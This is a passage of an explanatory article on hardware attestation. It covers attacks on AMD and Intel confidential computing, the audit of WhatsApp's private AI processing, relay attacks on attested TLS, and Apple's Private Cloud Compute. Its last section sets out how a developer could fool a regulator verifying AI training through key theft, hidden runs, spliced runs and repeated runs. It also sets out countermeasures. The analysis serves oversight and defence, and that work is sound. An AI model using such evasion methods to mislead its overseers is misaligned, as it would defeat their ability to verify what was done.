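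*SKYFALL* describes an attack that reads leftover data from the cache. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of the address to guess which of several cache slots holds the data it needs. Many addresses have the same hash, so an attacker who controls the host can pick one whose hash matches that of the victim's address. The processor then briefly uses the victim's data before it detects the mistake. The researchers recovered parts of a virtual machine's state and decrypted AMD microcode. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both attacks in November. Skyfall exposed data but did not allow the host to change memory or forge reports, as Mior did.

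AMD assigned Skyfall a number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, but Intel did not assign one to TEE.fail, according to the Ritual engineer. Customers who use the catalog to decide what to patch will therefore see Skyfall, a software attack, and may miss TEE.fail, a physical one, although a forged TDX quote could harm them just as much.

A host can also attack a virtual machine without breaking the processor. When an operating system starts, it receives tables from the host that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs. The BadAML attack uses these programs to read and write the virtual machine's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on SEV-SNP. TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but the Ritual engineer reports that Google's cloud published no signed values to compare those measurements with. A customer there could check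 that the start-up firmware was the version Google intended, but could not verify the tables the host supplied with it.

TDX has had software flaws too. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) listed four disclosures relevant to its systems. Two concerned Intel software that Flashbots did not use. The other two concerned the TDX module and the processor's microcode, and fixes were ready before the flaws became public. Flashbots said that these two did not affect BuilderNet because it had no untrusted privileged users. It also said that the machines hosting BuilderNet's nodes would get the patches shortly. If the people who control those machines count as trusted users, BuilderNet was again relying on its choice of operators.

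A fix was available on the day of disclosure, which is a clear improvement on the months that some PC owners waited for SGX patches, but verifiers still have to require servers to have it. If Intel follows the schedule it used for the TDX flaws of February 2026, verifiers that use its default reference data will accept servers without the August patches until August 2027.

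## WhatsApp's and Apple's private AI processing in the cloud

WhatsApp encrypts messages on the sender's phone, and only the recipients' phones can decrypt them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, therefore can't read the messages, and the AI models on its servers can't summarize them. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which sends messages to confidential virtual machines in Meta's data centers when a user asks for AI help. In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that nobody outside the conversation could read them, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". A failure of this system could expose much more than a failure of Signal's contact discovery enclave, which receives only phone numbers.

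### How a request reaches the model

When a user asks for a summary, the app first obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. The app then sends the request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which can see the phone's network address but not the contents of the request. Fastly removes the address before passing the request to Meta. This is meant to stop Meta from sending a particular person's messages to a machine it has tampered with. It works only if Fastly and Meta don't share what they know, which they have agreed by contract not to do.

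The phone then checks the attestation report of the "orchestrator", a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and sets up an encrypted connection to it. The orchestrator forwards the messages to another protected machine, which runs the language model on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The phone relies on the orchestrator to check this second machine. The machines are supposed to keep nothing once they have answered.

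Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a design paper last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs. Meta considers both hard to tap because the memory is inside the chip's package and the links are very fast.

Meta wanted the system to withstand its own employees, including those with lasting physical access to the servers. AMD's security guarantees exclude physical attacks on memory, so Meta had promised more than its supplier had. Meta could address those attacks only by controlling which machines the phones trust.

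### Code and settings outside the measurement

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws before launch. Six consultants with full access to the source code worked on the review in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Another company, NCC Group, reported 21 more in its own audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

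Two of the high-severity issues let an insider run their own code on a machine that still passed attestation. In the first, after the processor had computed the measurement, the virtual machine read settings from a disk supplied by the host. One file on this disk set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. The LD_PRELOAD variable makes Linux load extra code into the program. An insider who controlled the host could set this variable and put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as an ordinary data file. The code would then run with full privileges and could copy every message. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and rejects LD_PRELOAD.

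The second issue, which the BadAML attack exploits, was that Meta had left the host's hardware tables out of the measurement. The auditors added a fake device to these tables and confirmed that it could write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta responded with its own start-up program, which checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

AMD's processor worked as designed in both cases, as Intel's did when researchers found race conditions in Signal's enclave. A measurement covers what a virtual machine contains at launch, but the machine's behavior also depends on data it reads later. Developers have to measure all of that data too, or write code that stays safe whatever the host supplies.

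The model itself was one such input. Meta stored the model's weights as Python "pickle" files, which can contain programs as well as numbers, and the virtual machine would have run any program hidden there. Meta changed how it loads these files but did not fix a related issue. The hash it publishes for a folder of model files or prompts leaves out the files' names, so someone could rename the files to make the machine use one in place of another without changing the hash, as long as the files stayed in the same order. Meta left this unfixed on the grounds that such files can no longer contain anything the machine would run.

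### A stolen key that never expired

The third flaw was a lack of freshness. Each protected machine created a key pair for its encrypted connections, and the attestation report authenticated the public key. But the report contained nothing from the connecting phone, so the same report worked for any number of phones. An attacker who stole the private key once could impersonate the machine indefinitely.

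Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers with no access to the protected servers could have exploited this. The engineers would buy an ordinary AMD server, start Meta's genuine software on it, and extract the private key by attacking the server's memory. They would then install an impostor system inside Meta's network to read each message and pass it on to the real system, so users would still get their summaries and notice nothing.

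Meta now puts a random number from the phone into every report, and the machine creates a new key pair for each connection, so a key stolen from one connection can't be used for the next.

The engineers could use their own server because the app accepted any genuine AMD processor. They might not have needed to attack one, since keys for signing attestation reports had been extracted from broken AMD chips and were freely available online. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. Someone with such a key could sign a fresh report for every phone, so the random number would not prevent the attack. The app also relied on the patch level stated in the report, which compromised firmware could falsify, rather than the one in AMD's certificate, which the firmware could not alter.

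Meta fixed the patch-level check, but Hess and colleagues list the problem of unknown chips as only partially resolved. Meta now publishes the identities of its machines in an external log, where outsiders can look for chips known to be compromised. It plans to add cryptographic proof of which machines are its own.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partially resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This is a little generous, since two of the four partially resolved issues were high-severity.

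### What a public log adds

The other partial fix concerned outsiders' ability to check Meta's software. To check a measurement of the software, a phone needs an expected value to compare it with. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines about once a week, so building each expected value into the app would be awkward. The app instead accepts any measurement that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed and entered in a log. Meta promises to give researchers the software behind each entry.

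The log doesn't prevent Meta from running malicious software, but it forces Meta to leave evidence. The auditors call this standard "eventual transparency". The risk of exposure is a useful deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose, provided someone is likely to find the evidence.

That was doubtful at the time of the audit. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, and the app did not check which one an entry came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this, but researchers still could not rebuild the images from public source code, as they can with Signal's enclave. They had to look for back doors in compiled software, where a single changed instruction might be enough to create one. Hess and colleagues give the example of a start-up program that compares only four bytes of a 32-byte hash. It would behave normally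 in every test, yet an insider could find a malicious file that matched those four bytes by trial and error. Meta has since automated its builds so that one engineer can't make such a change without leaving a record, and it is still working on letting outsiders reproduce the builds.

Another weakness is that a base image could go out of service before any outsider has examined it. Meta may delay releasing an image, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains security fixes that other companies have not yet announced, and base images expire within weeks.

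Users also have to trust Cloudflare. Many public logs combine their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets outsiders detect if the operator has altered or removed an old entry. Meta says in a footnote to its design paper that Cloudflare's is "a simple log" without a Merkle tree.

Meta shows the models and their instructions only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Yet even a model that contains no code can leak information. Meta engineers could train one to give unusually long answers when a message contains certain words, and then watch for long encrypted replies. Hess and colleagues rated this as low severity, but warned that the engineers could then use some other flaw to target the users they had picked out. Meta left the issue unresolved, replying that the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal very little about unidentified users.

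### A genuine report on the wrong connection

The auditors missed a weakness in how WhatsApp and several other services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, and the server replies with the other half. Both use these to compute a session secret that an eavesdropper can't work out, and derive their encryption keys from it. The server also sends a public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. On the web, a certificate authority confirms whose public key it is, but in "attested TLS" an attestation report can do this instead.

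Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues studied services that send the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found two ways to make a client accept a genuine report but send its data to the wrong machine.

In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the client's connection to a machine that runs the expected software but is in a data center where the attacker has access to the hardware. According to slides from the developers' conference FOSDEM (2026), this is possible because the measurement doesn't include the machine's hostname and no certificate authority confirms the machine's identity. WhatsApp's acceptance of any AMD chip created a similar danger.

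In a relay attack, the client receives a report from the genuine machine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The attacker intercepts the client's random number and sends it to the genuine machine over a separate connection. The genuine machine returns a signed report containing that number, and the attacker forwards the report to the client. If the client checks only the number, it treats the attacker's machine as genuine and encrypts its data for the attacker.

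*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways of binding a report to a connection, none of which prevents relaying. A developer can put one of four values in the report, or one of three combinations of them. Two of the values are random numbers from the client, which an attacker can forward. Another, the "early exporter", is a value that TLS computes before the two sides share a session secret.

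The last value, the server's public key, gives real protection because the attacker can't sign the handshake without the private key inside the genuine machine. But an attacker who steals the private key can run their own key exchange with the client, sign it with that key, and present the genuine report. Combining the values doesn't prevent this, since none of them depends on the session secret.

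A report that included a value derived from the session secret would stop the attack even if the private key leaked. The attacker would share one secret with the client and a different one with the genuine machine, so the report would not match the client's connection. The strongest version of this defense ties the report to the key that encrypts the application's data. That key doesn't exist until the end of the handshake, so Sardar and colleagues urge developers to send the report after the handshake.

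### How much a stolen connection key matters

The public catalog of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry names only Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data, but the researchers found the same weakness in other products:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory on March 23, 2026, and later tied reports to the session in version 0.9.0 |
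| Sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived on July 22 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory on July 29, but still vulnerable in September according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Privasys | Advisories on September 3, and a move to attestation after the handshake in two of its libraries the next day |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September according to Sardar and colleagues, with no apparent public reply from Meta |

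Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. But Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, point out that an attacker would have to both intercept the connection and extract a private key from the protected machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove which organization owns a machine, goes further and treats binding the report to the server's certificate as robust, assuming that only a physical attack could leak the key.

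That assumption is too optimistic. WhatsApp's flaw with environment variables would have let an insider access the machine's secrets using only software. Sardar and colleagues also mention a defect in some AMD processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A private key made from such numbers might be guessable, although nobody has shown this happened in an attested TLS product.

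However, an attacker who can read a private key from a machine's memory can probably read the users' messages there too. Tying the report to the session helps most when the key leaks in some other way, or when the attacker has only brief access and wants to eavesdrop elsewhere.

WhatsApp seems less exposed to relay attacks than first reported. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) listed it among the systems whose attestation reports bind only the client's random number, which would have let an attacker relay reports without stealing anything. Sardar and colleagues now say that Meta's updated specification also binds the public key. WhatsApp's system probably did so all along, because the attack that auditors described in 2025 already required stealing the private key. Each connection now has its own key, so an attacker would have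 to extract it during the handshake. The attacker would probably also need to be inside Meta's network, because WhatsApp wraps the connection in further layers of encryption. But the system is meant to keep insiders out, and Meta's October 2026 paper still describes sending the report during the handshake.

According to Sardar, the auditors missed the problem because they did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. Trail of Bits has since recommended computing the report over a value derived from the handshake, which is similar to the researchers' own fix.

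Some companies prefer other repairs. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw is in the protocol, not the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells a product that first attests a machine, then gives it a secret for authenticating later connections. That avoids sending reports during the handshake, but the secret still has to reach the right machine and stay there. Flashbots switched to tying reports to the session and then ran into limitations, which it discusses in *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose attesting that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine. Their system holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds, and existing applications can use it without changes.

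### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers built around Apple's own chips. The security blog Unmitigated Risk says the system takes Signal's approach further, because Apple publishes every production version of the software to a transparency log and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry in that log.

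Apple also controls how the servers are made. It said in 2024 that it inspects the components with high-resolution imaging before sealing each server, and checks the servers again when they reach the data center. These checks address the danger that someone could fit an interposer or extract a key before delivery, which AMD and Intel leave to their customers. Apple also avoids the problem WhatsApp had with unknown chips, because an attacker can't buy one of Apple's servers and pass it off as part of the service.

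This control also means that Apple's users depend on one company for almost everything. Apple designs the chip that signs the attestation, operates the server, and writes the phone software that checks the attestation. At WhatsApp, AMD vouches for the processor and Cloudflare for the log, so Meta would need their help, or a flaw in their work, to deceive users about what it runs.

Apple has tried to make up for this by inviting scrutiny. In October 2024 it released tools that let researchers run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, published the source code of some components, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious attacks.

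It is unclear whether anyone had published a break of Private Cloud Compute by December 2026. If nobody had, that would be some evidence that the software is secure, because outsiders can examine it and have a financial reason to attack it. It would be much weaker evidence about the hardware. Researchers could develop TEE.fail and DDRop on servers like those their targets used, but Apple doesn't sell its servers, and tests in a virtual machine on a Mac can't show how well a real server resists a probe on its memory. Someone who found a way in might also report it privately for the reward, or keep it secret and use it. Private Cloud Compute has existed for only about two and a half years, and SGX had been in PCs for about three when Foreshadow became public.

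## What the record means for attesting AI training

A company that trains a large AI model may have to convince a regulator, a customer or a foreign government that its account of the training is true. One proposal is for the servers to sign a record of the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims that such records might support, for example that the total computation stayed below a threshold or that the developer did not use a prohibited dataset.

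Suppose a developer owns 1,000 servers with working attestation and trains a model on them for 90 days. It has promised a regulator that it will stay under a compute limit and won't train on a certain collection of medical records. It breaks both promises and needs signed records that hide this.

### Prototypes of signed training records

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that trains a model in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The virtual machine hashes the dataset, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished weights. TDX signs these hashes together with the GPU's report. A verifier can then check, without seeing the data or the weights, that a particular program turned particular inputs into a particular model.

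Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk. The host could swap a record on that disk after the program had hashed it, so the prototype hashes each record as it uses it and multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in any order. If the host replaces the third record with one that hashes to 2, the remainder is 8. The program also attaches each record's index number before hashing it, so the host can't pass off one record as another.

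Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The hashing added about 24 minutes to a 401-minute run, but only a few seconds when the dataset fitted in memory. The added time is therefore not much of an objection, at least at this scale.

The security argument is weaker. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, but assumed that the signing key never leaves Intel's enclave. They cite TEE.fail and exclude memory interposers and physical GPU swaps from their threat model. They also leave proofs of training across many servers to future work. The developer in the example has 1,000 servers and can buy an interposer, so the prototype doesn't cover the developer's training run or easiest way to cheat.

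*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, describes a way to track a model from data preparation to deployment. At each stage, a TDX machine signs hashes of what went in and what came out, adds the hash of the previous stage's record, and sends the new record to a public append-only log. Nobody can later change one stage's record without breaking the chain. In tests on two existing language models, training took less than 8% longer.

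Spoczynski and colleagues consider a producer who misrepresents a model to get around regulation, but they assume hardware with no known vulnerabilities and exclude physical attacks and side channels. Their prototype also does not attest the GPU. Excluding physical attacks is odd if the producer owns the servers, because a dishonest producer could open them and tamper with the hardware.

EQTY Lab sells a similar system, Verifiable Compute. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), keys in the CPU and GPU sign a session key and a record of the software first loaded. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later. Intel, whose processors the system uses, advertises the system's records as lasting for years and able to satisfy auditors. *Technical Options* described the signatures as difficult to fake because the keys are in secure hardware memory.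 Four months later, the TEE.fail researchers announced that they had extracted an Intel certification key.

All three systems inherit the weaknesses of the processors they run on, and none protects against an owner who uses an interposer. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) puts it, hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

### True hashes and misleading programs

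Even with perfect hardware, the regulator would have to understand the program that produced the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes "training" code that only overwrites the model's weights with values the developer computed elsewhere and hid in the dataset. All the hashes would still be correct. The developer could also hide a forbidden model's weights inside output that looks harmless, or use settings that the measurement leaves out, as an insider could have done at WhatsApp.

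A hash is also poor evidence that something was absent. If the developer changes one character in the medical records, their hash changes completely, so the regulator can't find them by searching for the old hash. Another attested program would have to search the whole dataset for the records, and the hash of that dataset would have to match the one in the training quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues' design allows this linking. The result would still depend on how well the search program recognizes reworded records.

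### One server is enough

It is tempting to think of a stolen key as an accident that could happen to any server. Suppose that strangers have a 0.1% chance each year of extracting a given server's key, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that they extract at least one of the 1,000 keys within a year is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Over five years it is more than 99%.

These numbers already look bad, and they understate the risk. A stranger who has one of the keys has little reason to forge a record of this developer's training, but the developer has one, and it doesn't have to wait for an accident. It can take a server out of the rack, restart it as often as it likes, and try again after each failure. TEE.fail's equipment is cheap, and its method is public. If the owner of a vulnerable server is willing to use that method, the chance of success is probably close to 100%,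 even if the developer owns only one server.

The other 999 servers don't provide much protection. In a common arrangement, each server works on its own share of the examples and sends the others its proposed changes to the weights. With one server's key, the developer can run that server's share outside TDX, train on the medical records there, and sign a quote that lists only permitted data. The other servers, whose own records are truthful, accept the changes because they appear to come from an attested machine. If the full dataset has ten trillion words, one server's share is ten billion, which is ample space for medical records.

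*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that training uses so many GPUs that an auditor may learn too little from one chip's trusted output. False output from one chip may still be enough to mislead the auditor.

Understating the amount of computation is harder. If the regulator relies on a single final quote, the developer can forge one in which the weights came from a shorter run. If the regulator requires an account of every server's time, the developer must extract many keys. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes per key, so 1,000 keys would take about 250 hours, plus the time to install the equipment. That is tedious but feasible for a company that can afford 1,000 AI servers.

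The 63% figure matters more to an honest developer. If a stranger publishes a key from one of its servers, the regulator can no longer tell that server's genuine quotes from forgeries, and the developer loses evidence it may need.

### A second, undisclosed run

The developer could also mislead the regulator without forging anything. It could run the attested program twice, once with the medical records and once without, and hand over only the quote from the run without them.

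Designers of enclave software have often overlooked that an operator can run extra copies of it. Of the 72 SGX applications that Briongos and colleagues studied, 14 were vulnerable to cloning, and 11 of those had no protection against rollback either. Databases fared worst, with nine of the 14 studied vulnerable. In the simplest attack, the operator starts two copies of a database and connects one customer to each. Both customers verify a genuine enclave, but neither sees the other's changes.

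Even an application with a counter can fail if two copies share it. For BI-SGX, a service that computes on private data, researchers had suggested numbering each stored item with a counter that only goes up, so that no two items could have the same number. Briongos and colleagues describe how an operator could get around this by running two copies and pausing each one after it raises the counter but before it reads the result. If the counter starts at 7, the two copies raise it to 9, then both read 9 and give their items that number. The operator can later supply whichever item it prefers.

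Briongos and colleagues classed cloning as not applicable to any of the seven machine-learning systems in their study, but they counted a system as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit the enclave's state. Their finding therefore offers limited reassurance about attesting AI training, because a second training run can make a developer's claim false without touching the first run's state.

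How much a hidden run matters depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims only that certain data produced a certain model, the claim remains true, and the regulator can check that the model's weights match the hash. But if the developer claims that it never trained on the medical records, or that its total computation stayed under the limit, the hidden run makes that claim false. The hidden run may also be short. If the developer copies the unfinished model on day 80 and adds the medical records only to the copy, the hidden model takes ten extra days of training.

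A developer can also repeat a run and report only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and the developer trains 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repeats would be expensive for a complete training run but not for a short final stage. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss the same kind of cherry-picking with a model's answers, and suggest that verifiers publish random numbers that expire and require the signed record to include them. This limits the time for retries but doesn't prevent them.

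Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster, a tool that lets an enclave detect copies of itself. The enclave fills a chosen part of the processor's cache and checks whether another copy is doing the same. This works well, but only for copies on the same machine, so it would miss any copies on the developer's 999 other machines.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to expose missing records. Each chip could keep a permanent count of the records it has signed, so that the regulator would notice if the developer withheld one. Chips could also slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that the regulator has their records. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the count in permanent storage on the chip, such as fuses that it can burn but not restore. If the count were in ordinary server memory, an owner might be able to use DDRop's interposer to drop the write that raises it.

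The regulator could also compare the records with the computing power available. The developer's servers provide 90,000 server-days in 90 days, so if the developer hands over records for 60,000, it has to explain the other 30,000. This check would detect a hidden run on known servers, provided the amount of computation is recorded accurately, but not a run in a data center the regulator doesn't know about.

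*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests another check: matching every publicly available model to a reported training run. A developer that secretly trained a model would then be unable to release it without raising questions, though it could still use the model internally.

### Checking a claim years later

Five years after a training run, a patient might sue because the model appears to reproduce details of their medical history. By then, Intel may no longer support the servers' processors, and someone may have published a new attack on them. The value of the run's attestation quote would depend on the type of attack and on whether anyone can show that the quote predates it.

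| Later discovery | Quote without an independent date | Quote in a public log before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A way to extract keys | Weak evidence, since someone could have signed it yesterday | Still useful, unless the signer already knew the method |
| A way to make a real server sign a false measurement | Weak evidence if a vulnerable server still exists | Still useful, unless the signer already knew the method |
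| A flaw that the server had a patch for when it signed | Still useful if the flaw exposes only keys for older patch levels | Still useful |
| A bug in the training program | Genuine, but the claim may be false | The date does not help |
| A break of the signature algorithm | Worthless | Still useful if the log's own cryptography holds |

The last row describes a realistic concern for records that people want to keep for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that chips with built-in cryptography can't switch to another method, so owners have to replace the hardware if the method becomes obsolete.

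To make a dated deposit, the developer can hash the quote, its certificates and its patch data together, then publish the hash in a log that someone else runs. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. If the developer later produces all three, anyone can check that they match the hash and therefore existed by the date the hash was published.

The deposit does not show how long before that date the server signed the quote. Because the verifier is not present during the run, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest including a timestamp, but in this example the developer would choose the timestamp. If the quote included a random number that somebody else had published on a given day, it would show that the server signed it on or after that day. A deposit also does not show that the key was still secret, or that the developer deposited records of all its runs.

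A developer that planned to cheat from the start could extract a key before training, forge the quote, and deposit it on time. The deposit might even make the forgery more convincing to a regulator, because the quote would predate the published attack. But someone may have used the attack in secret long before it was published. The weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail was about four years old when researchers published the attacks.

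Deposits are more useful if the developer makes them throughout the run. If it makes 90 daily deposits, each including a hash of that day's weights, it can't invent a new history after learning what the regulator is looking for. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to falsify the record from the first day and keep it consistent with the final model.

Leaked private data has no comparable remedy. Secret Network's users would not regain their privacy by proving when they made their transactions. But a key stolen in 2031 can't change which data trained a model in 2026. The theft only weakens the evidence. If the developer has kept the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the weights, it can provide new evidence by letting the regulator repeat parts of the training.

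Signal protects its users' privacy by keeping as little data as possible, since a later thief can't take what Signal no longer has. A developer that needs to prove how it trained a model, by contrast, has reason to keep its training data, because that data is its best evidence if someone doubts its attestation quotes.

### Inspecting and repeating the work

Training is in some ways easier to verify than the earlier cases. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large runs will probably take place in a few big data centers as long as nobody restricts them. A regulator can know who runs these sites, visit them and interview the staff, whereas a Secret Network node could have an anonymous operator. The regulator can also take weeks over a check, but a disc player has to finish quickly so the film can start. *Mechanisms to Verify* also describes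 how a developer might cheat if governments ban large runs, by secretly spreading the work over several smaller sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

Training is harder to protect when the developer owns the hardware. BuilderNet's operators can't physically reach the hardware they rent, but in the example, the guards at the data center work for the developer. Renting servers from a cloud company would help if that company had no stake in the model, but some cloud companies, such as Google, also train their own models.

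*AIBoMGen* (2026) separates the two roles without TEEs. Its platform runs a fixed training program and signs the record, and customers may upload only data and settings. That prevents a customer from lying about the run, but everyone has to trust the platform's operator, which would be the developer itself if it has its own data center.

Random inspections are a poor way to find a single modified server. An inspector who opens 50 of the 1,000 servers has a 5% chance of choosing the modified one, and would have to open 950 for a 95% chance. The developer may also have removed the interposer as soon as it had the key. Seals and cameras would be better, but only if installed before the developer could handle the machines.

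Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about the security features in current AI chips and the next generation. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential-computing and related security technologies. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and they calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider using separate devices to record network traffic or power use. Specialists could design these devices for security alone, but few exist yet, and both sides would have to inspect them for hidden functions.

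Random sampling works much better on the training itself. The regulator can take the saved weights from before a step, repeat the step with the declared data, and see whether it gets the weights that the developer saved afterwards. If the developer falsified *k* steps and the regulator repeats each step with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 1%, the regulator has a 63% chance of catching a developer who falsified 100 steps, and more than a 99% chance if they falsified 500. A large collection of medical records would probably affect many steps, even if only one server used it.

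The method is vulnerable to what Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing", in which the developer presents pieces of different runs as one run. Only the few steps where the pieces join are false, so a random sample will probably miss them. The regulator therefore also needs a test that takes little enough computation to run on every step.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine the two. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each training step, checks that the fingerprint after one step matches the fingerprint before the next, and then repeats about 1% of the steps in full. They tested it on models with up to two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer. The system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to meaningfully affect the model.

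Liu and Sharma do not use chip attestation. Their practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the log. They assume that the trainer can't copy or modify this program, which is a strong assumption given that researchers undid the obfuscation of CyberLink's code. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a CPU enclave for a similar purpose. The enclave checks an untrusted GPU by recomputing samples of its work, but an owner who can forge the CPU's quotes could skip those checks.

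The regulator can avoid both problems by waiting until the developer has deposited hashes of its data and saved weights, then choosing the steps itself and repeating them on computers the developer has never controlled. Baker and colleagues call these computers a "trusted cluster". The regulator would guard the hardware, and the developer would monitor what information left the building, because the cluster would have to process the developer's data and weights. This would remove the developer's main advantage, unlimited access to the machine that signs the evidence. It would not reveal a run that the developer never declared, so the regulator would still have to account for the missing server-days.
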